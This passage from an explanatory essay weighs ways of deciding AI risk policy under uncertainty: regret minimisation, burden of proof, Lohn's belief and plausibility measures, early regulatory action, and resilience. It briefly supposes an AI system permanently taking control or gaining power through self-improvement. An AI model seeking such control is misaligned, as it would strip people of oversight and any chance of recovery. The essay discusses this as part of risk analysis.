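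Total ignorance does little to support either side. If p could be anything from 0 to 100%, minimising the worst regret would mean spending up to 250 units on the precaution, as though p were 50%. But the same reasoning would justify spending as much to prevent any imaginable disaster, including one that only advanced AI could stop. These methods are useful only to people who know enough to rule out some possibilities.

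### Burden of proof and irreversibility

In the example, supporters of the 10-unit precaution can't prove that p is above 2%, and opponents can't prove that it is below. Whichever side bears the burden of proof will lose, whatever the precaution costs. EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a podcast on which Cowen argued that the people who fear AI need to make a more convincing case, while Hendrycks wants developers to show that AI is safe.

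Minimising regret suggests a compromise in which costlier precautions need stronger evidence. The range of 0.1% to 10% is enough to justify a precaution that costs 10 units, but justifying one that costs 30 would require raising the bottom of the range above 2%. The size of the catastrophe also matters. If it would cost 100,000 units instead of 1,000, the 30-unit precaution would save 50 units even at a probability of 0.1%, so it would be worth taking. This is why people who think extinction is far worse than any other disaster often support precautions without agreeing on a probability.

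People also have a reason to wait and learn when a catastrophe cannot be undone. Suppose a year's delay costs 3 units and would reveal whether p is 0.1% or 10%. People would then buy the 30-unit precaution only if p was 10%. Their regret would be 3 units in either case, while going ahead at once without the precaution could leave them with a regret of 20.

The delay is worth so much in this example because of three assumptions that favor it: a year is enough to settle the question, nobody else builds the dangerous system in the meantime, and the delay ends on time. Cowen would dispute at least the second. Delay also has its own irreversible harms, because some patients might die before AI helps find a cure.

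### Separating ignorance from chance

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) suggests that experts often disagree about AI because a single probability mixes up chance and ignorance. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence justifies 1/6 confidence in rolling a star, because you know of only one. But as many as four sides could have stars, because you have ruled out only two. If you expect the hidden sides to resemble the ones you have seen, you might put the probability at 1/3.

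Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief and the 4/6 Plausibility. An expert can express both with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then

Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, and probability = C/(C + N).

Suppose experts divide a total of 1 among "catastrophe", "no catastrophe" and "don't know". An expert who answers 0.25, 0.75 and 0 gives a catastrophe a probability of 25%. An expert who answers 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 gives the same probability if the "don't know" share is left out, but admits to knowing almost nothing.

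In a study that Lohn cites, a group of people concerned about AI put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same Belief, 0.05%. They would then agree on how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is, but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. Nobody asked the groups for their Belief, so we can't tell whether it was the same. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

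The answers can make a large difference when someone combines several experts' views. Suppose two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If the remainder is instead certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the experts contradict each other 29% of the time. Dempster's rule discards the contradictions and scales up what is left, which gives a Belief of 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the contradictions as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

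Lohn acknowledges that having several rules that can give such different and sometimes strange results is a serious shortcoming. The rules also assume that the experts' evidence is independent. If both experts have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a third method that works more like an average.

You can easily work out how much of a die you haven't seen because you know it has six sides, but nobody knows how many possible outcomes AI has. An expert who reports 60% ignorance is therefore guessing at the size of what they don't know, and assuming that evidence from today's systems applies to future ones. Lohn concedes that the new numbers, like probabilities, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable". Their main use is to stop people from mistaking a lack of evidence for evidence of safety or danger. They aren't enough to choose an action, though a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of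 10% could sometimes supply the range that the regret calculation needs. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility don't always bound the probability, particularly when experts disagree.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Kolt and colleagues think regulators should be ready to act on partial information, because by the time anyone properly understands an AI system's abilities and effects, it may be too late to intervene effectively. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best at the beginning, when officials know least.

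The case for acting early depends on how costs grow. When a failure can spread from one system to the next, delay may multiply the damage, while the cost of acting early often grows at a steady rate. Suppose the total damage starts at 1 unit and doubles every week, and a safeguard that would prevent it costs 2 units a week. After six weeks, the damage would be 64 units and the safeguard would have cost 12. If the damage grew by only 1 unit a week, it would reach 7 units in that time, and the safeguard would cost more than it saved.

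Kolt and colleagues therefore want regulators to require less evidence before they intervene in closely connected systems. A regulator might tighten safety standards based on interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, instead of waiting for the final results. They also prefer open-ended standards to detailed rules meant to anticipate everything, and want regulators to keep gathering information and revising the rules. The European Union's AI Act, for example, lets officials change the list of high-risk uses, but it is unclear what information would lead them to do so.

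This approach doesn't require anyone to know the probability of a catastrophe, but regulators do have to predict which failures will spread quickly and which will stay contained. Even Perrow overestimated how far computer failures would spread in the year 2000. The approach also assumes that the losses from early intervention add up rather than multiply. If AI speeds up research, including research on AI itself, the benefits lost through delay might multiply too.

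Companies may also adapt to whatever threshold a regulator picks. In *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, Paz (2025) warns that firms restructure their products or move functions to other countries to stay outside regulatory categories. Paz adds that an intervention that would have worked early may fail once a market has settled around a few companies or designs. This supports acting early, but it also means early regulatory mistakes may be hard to correct.

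### Preparing for harm of any kind

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one. They think resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, has been neglected the most.

Kapoor and Narayanan had defended resilience earlier in the year in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to Thompson (2026), *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. By their account, Thompson argued that AI has emergent risks unknown even to its developers, and that these justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan answered that such restrictions rely on a single chokepoint. They estimated that models anyone can download are only months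 behind the best ones, so restrictions would gain little time unless governments kept making them harsher.

Resilience works whether or not anyone has identified the threat's source. By screening their orders, companies that make synthetic DNA can obstruct someone building a biological weapon, whether or not that person uses AI. Hospitals and power companies can use AI to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that even before language models, automated tools were far better than unaided people at finding such flaws, and that they helped defenders as well as attackers. They concede that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites in the early days of the internet, and they don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default.

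In the worked example, resilience would reduce the harm from the catastrophe instead of its probability. Halving the harm from 1,000 units to 500 reduces the expected harm as much as halving the probability. Resilience may also reduce the damage from disasters that nobody has thought of, which tests for named abilities can miss. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) offers a way to assess how vulnerable and resilient a country is to advanced AI.

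In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give a further reason to prepare instead of predict. They think AI's effects on society are harder to forecast than the technology itself, because those effects emerge from how people use it. They call Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the years up to 2026 eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects. The popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, and the AI manipulation of elections that many people had predicted did not happen.

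The case for resilience also depends on several forecasts, including that people will have time to adapt. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expected the transformative effects of AI to unfold "over decades", and the guide rejects scenarios in which AI becomes vastly more powerful very quickly. Kapoor and colleagues now expect AI's abilities to keep improving fast, but they still think that people and organisations will change slowly enough to limit how quickly AI has these effects. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available. If governments could keep dangerous models out of circulation for years with only modest drawbacks, restrictions would look much better.

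Somebody also has to do the preparing, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the United States government has a poor record of funding and coordinating it. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warned in December that AI was becoming part of the core functioning of American critical infrastructure faster than people could guard against the risks.

Above all, resilience only works if people can recover from the harm. Backup generators and paper records help a hospital through a cyberattack, but nothing similar would help after human extinction or after an AI system had permanently taken control. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think an AI system could gain that much power by improving itself, because many of the limits on what it can do come from laws, institutions and the physical world. They may be right, but this is also a forecast about a complex system, so someone who rejects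 all such forecasts can't rely on resilience alone.
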